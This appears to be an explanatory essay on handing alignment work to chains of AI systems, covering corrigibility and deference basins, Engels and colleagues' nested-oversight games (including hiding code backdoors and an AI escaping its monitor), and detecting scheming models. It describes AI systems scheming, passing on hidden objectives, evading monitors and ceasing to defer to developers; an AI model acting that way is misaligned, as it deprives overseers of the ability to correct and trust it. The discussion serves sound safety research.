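The latest system in a chain is much more likely to be sound if systems can repair faults they inherit. Suppose that a sound system builds a faulty successor 5 percent of the time, as before, but that a faulty system has a 50 percent chance of noticing the fault and building a sound successor. After ten steps, the latest system has about a 91 percent chance of being sound. That probability stays about the same as the chain grows, because repairs balance new faults.

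This works only for faults that leave the system willing and able to look for them, and only if it finds them before they do serious damage. A schemer would be unwilling to look. If each step has a 1 percent chance of producing a schemer that passes its hidden objective on to every successor, the chance of avoiding one is about 90 percent after ten steps and 37 percent after a hundred. An honest system may be unable to find a fault that affects the reasoning it would use to search. Other systems could help, but copies of the same model probably share its blind spots, so Clymer would use a population of systems that go wrong in different ways.

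### The basins of corrigibility and good deference

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) gives an early argument for expecting later AI systems in a chain to correct mistakes in earlier ones. Most agents prefer successors that share their own goals, so if developers get a system's goals slightly wrong, its successors will inherit the mistake and may add to it. A corrigible system, in Christiano's broad sense, helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system, correct it and stay in control. It would rather build a successor that shares its overseers' preferences, even if it has misunderstood some of them itself.

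Suppose such a system runs the power station and wrongly believes its operators care more about output than about safety margins. It also knows they would want such misunderstandings fixed, so it has a reason to make any successor it designs better at learning what they want.

Developers would then only have to get close enough for this process to begin. The starting points from which it works are called the basin of corrigibility, because a ball placed anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom. Christiano compares the chain of systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, so that a stumble does little harm.

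If an AI system cooperates only because it has the same long-term goals as its overseers, a small difference in those goals could lead it to work against them. Christiano therefore wants a system that acts on its overseers' current preferences, including their wish to be able to switch it off. He called the argument "not at all formal" and accepted that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations.

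Greenblatt's "basin of good deference" is a broader version of the same idea. A corrigible system might accept every correction and still build a bad successor because neither it nor its overseers noticed what was wrong. Systems in the basin don't have to be perfect at the start, but as well as being corrigible, they must be competent and wise enough to build successors that are better than themselves in all these respects, without causing a catastrophe on the way.

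Greenblatt says it is unclear whether this basin exists, how it works, or how easily developers could get a system into it, although he is fairly confident that something like it exists. He also tentatively estimates that, with a good start and roughly a month's lead over outside dangers, the systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, but most of the difficulty lies in getting that good start.

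Repair also has to keep pace with capability. Greenblatt considers the possibility that keeping systems in the basin takes ten times as much research as making them more capable. A developer could do that extra research only if it was far ahead of its rivals, or if its systems could persuade or force the rivals to slow down. He expects that little extra research will be needed eventually, but he doesn't know how much would be needed in the years when it matters most.

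### Faults that testing can't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that developers would quickly fix the faults they can see, then "run out of fuel" before reaching the important ones. The essay compares them to engineers building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. The engineers will soon fix the leaks and reduce the drag, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no test on a lake can show whether it will. Shipbuilders can still succeed because they know how to calculate the forces a storm exerts and how strong each part must be.

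The equivalent of the storm for an AI system might come after it has finished ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it behaves as it does. It might then stop deferring to its developers, just as people sometimes drop habits they learned from their parents once they examine them carefully. Developers have no theory that predicts such changes. If they see bad behaviour and train against it, it will probably stop, but they won't know whether they removed its cause.

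The system's honesty may not help much either. A system that will abandon its habits on reflection can't report this beforehand because, like its developers, it can only guess what it will do. This is a serious problem for both basins, since a system has to recognise a fault before it can repair it.

The essay accepts that better tests and better tools for reading a model's internals would reduce the risk, but predicts that the benefit would level off quickly and concludes that this route to very capable AI is "near guaranteed to fail". The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. The conclusion rests on imagining designs that would pass every test and go wrong later, and the essay acknowledges that this exercise can exaggerate the danger by rewarding people for thinking of unlikely flaws.

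Clymer would answer that each step should be small, so that tests on one system give strong evidence about the next. This should help with faults that grow gradually. But a system that takes on slightly longer projects at each step may still suddenly begin to question its own goals.

### Nested oversight in four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to model a chain of overseers quantitatively. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The researchers first studied a single step in four games. In each, a Guard, representing the overseer, plays against a Houdini that tries to get past it.

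- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them (the Houdini).
- In Debate, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program so that a particular input makes it give the wrong output. The Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the system escaped.

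To measure general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. Each model also received two ratings for every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

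In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which is good news for oversight. Backdoor Code was more worrying because Houdinis gained more from extra capability than Guards did. But this was because more capable Houdinis were more likely to write backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed when the strongest Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

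| Game | Estimated success of oversight (%) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 |
| Wargames | 9.4 |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who guesses at random would be right half the time. The success rates generally fall further for larger gaps.

With more steps, each Guard faces an opponent closer to its own level, but more Guards have to win. Suppose that both ratings in a game rise one point for every point of general capability, and that a Guard has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. The first Guard is 400 points less capable than the strongest Houdini, so if it faces that Houdini directly, its advantage is only 400 points and it wins 91 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each Guard wins about 97 percent of the time, so both win about 94 percent of the time. Three steps do slightly worse than two, and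 four do worse than three.

If the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, a single step succeeds only 9 percent of the time, and splitting it in two reduces this to 6 percent. Dividing a large gap into smaller ones therefore helps only if the overseer already has an advantage at the task.

In the fitted results for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gained more from capability than Houdinis did, the best number of steps rose with the size of the capability gap. In those for Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range, but a single step was best for very capable Houdinis.

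These percentages don't estimate how likely a real chain is to end safely. The researchers told the Houdinis to cheat, so the figures apply only if the stronger system is already trying to defeat its overseer. The games are also simple. Engels and colleagues say dependence between steps could make errors build up or shrink. More importantly, their analysis assumes that a system becomes trustworthy if its Guard wins. Catching a system that planted a backdoor doesn't make it honest, so the Guard would still have to correct it or replace it with a better one.

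### Could an early system recognise the hard part?

In the discussion under Clymer's post, a commenter called Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, asked how an overseer who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI system to provide good ones. He imagined Open Philanthropy in 2020 wanting a system that would say honestly whether the foundation's belief in distant AI timelines was groundless. The foundation may train the system only on its own material. Whenever it holds an essay contest on what it has got wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who argues that AI is even less dangerous than the foundation thought. Training on those judges' verdicts would presumably produce a system that reassures them.

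Clymer agreed that training a system to say what people want to hear would fail. He expects developers to train systems mainly on tasks with known answers, with a little scalable oversight at the end. Another participant pointed out that this relies on the hope that good performance on problems people can check will carry over to one they can't. This is Carlsmith's generalisation problem, which nobody in the exchange solved.

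A different commenter asked what developers should do when they catch a system scheming. If they train against the detector that exposed it, they may only make it better at hiding. One reply was to discard the model, train a new one by a different method, and use the detector only to decide which models to keep. Suppose half of all models scheme, and the detector catches 80 percent of the schemers and never raises a false alarm. Of every ten models, five aren't scheming and one is a schemer that the detector missed, so about 17 percent of the models that pass are schemers. If developers instead train every model until the detector no longer flags it, passing may be no evidence that a model isn't scheming, and the figure could still be 50 percent.

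Selection is safer than training against the detector, but if developers try enough methods, they will tend to find ones that produce schemers the detector misses. Clymer thinks avoiding such deception in the first system is the main problem people need to solve, and that people can make progress on it through experiments. Yudkowsky doubts that a system could imitate him well without becoming dangerous. If he is right, the chain would fail at the first system.

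Other critics, including Wentworth, worry more about systems that unintentionally produce bad research that looks good. This may be harder to notice than scheming. Auditors can look for schemers by checking for suspicious reasoning or for behaviour that differs between tests and real use, but a system that mistakes a bad argument for a good one shows neither sign.

Greenblatt replies to the related worry about poor judgement that human researchers would face the same problem, so it counts against deferring only if another plan doesn't rely on people like today's alignment researchers. Carlsmith would have AI systems start with the experimental research that people know how to judge. The disagreement is largely about what the hard part of alignment is. If the hard part is mostly experiments that people can interpret, early systems could make real progress on it. If it requires a new theory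 that existing experts wouldn't recognise, systems that match those experts might not recognise it either, and working faster would produce more of the wrong research.

### Slowing down instead

Neither Greenblatt nor Carlsmith presents delegation as the ideal plan. Greenblatt writes mainly about developers who have to defer in a rush, and says that buying more time for safety work would be "highly preferable". Carlsmith considers long global pauses and ways of increasing human ability, such as running detailed copies of human brains on computers. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these, but says that efforts to automate alignment research need restraint on capabilities to have enough time. Automated research could strengthen the case for a pause by producing clear evidence of danger.

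The leading laboratories moved some way towards this view in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry doesn't need a general slowdown.

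Outside evaluators could tell the public whether a company's staff still understand and check the work of its AI systems, but letting them in doesn't commit the company to slowing down. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

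The pauses so far have also been shorter than deference would require. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Greenblatt expects that testing whether AI systems are fit to take over would be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months, and much easier if they had a few years.
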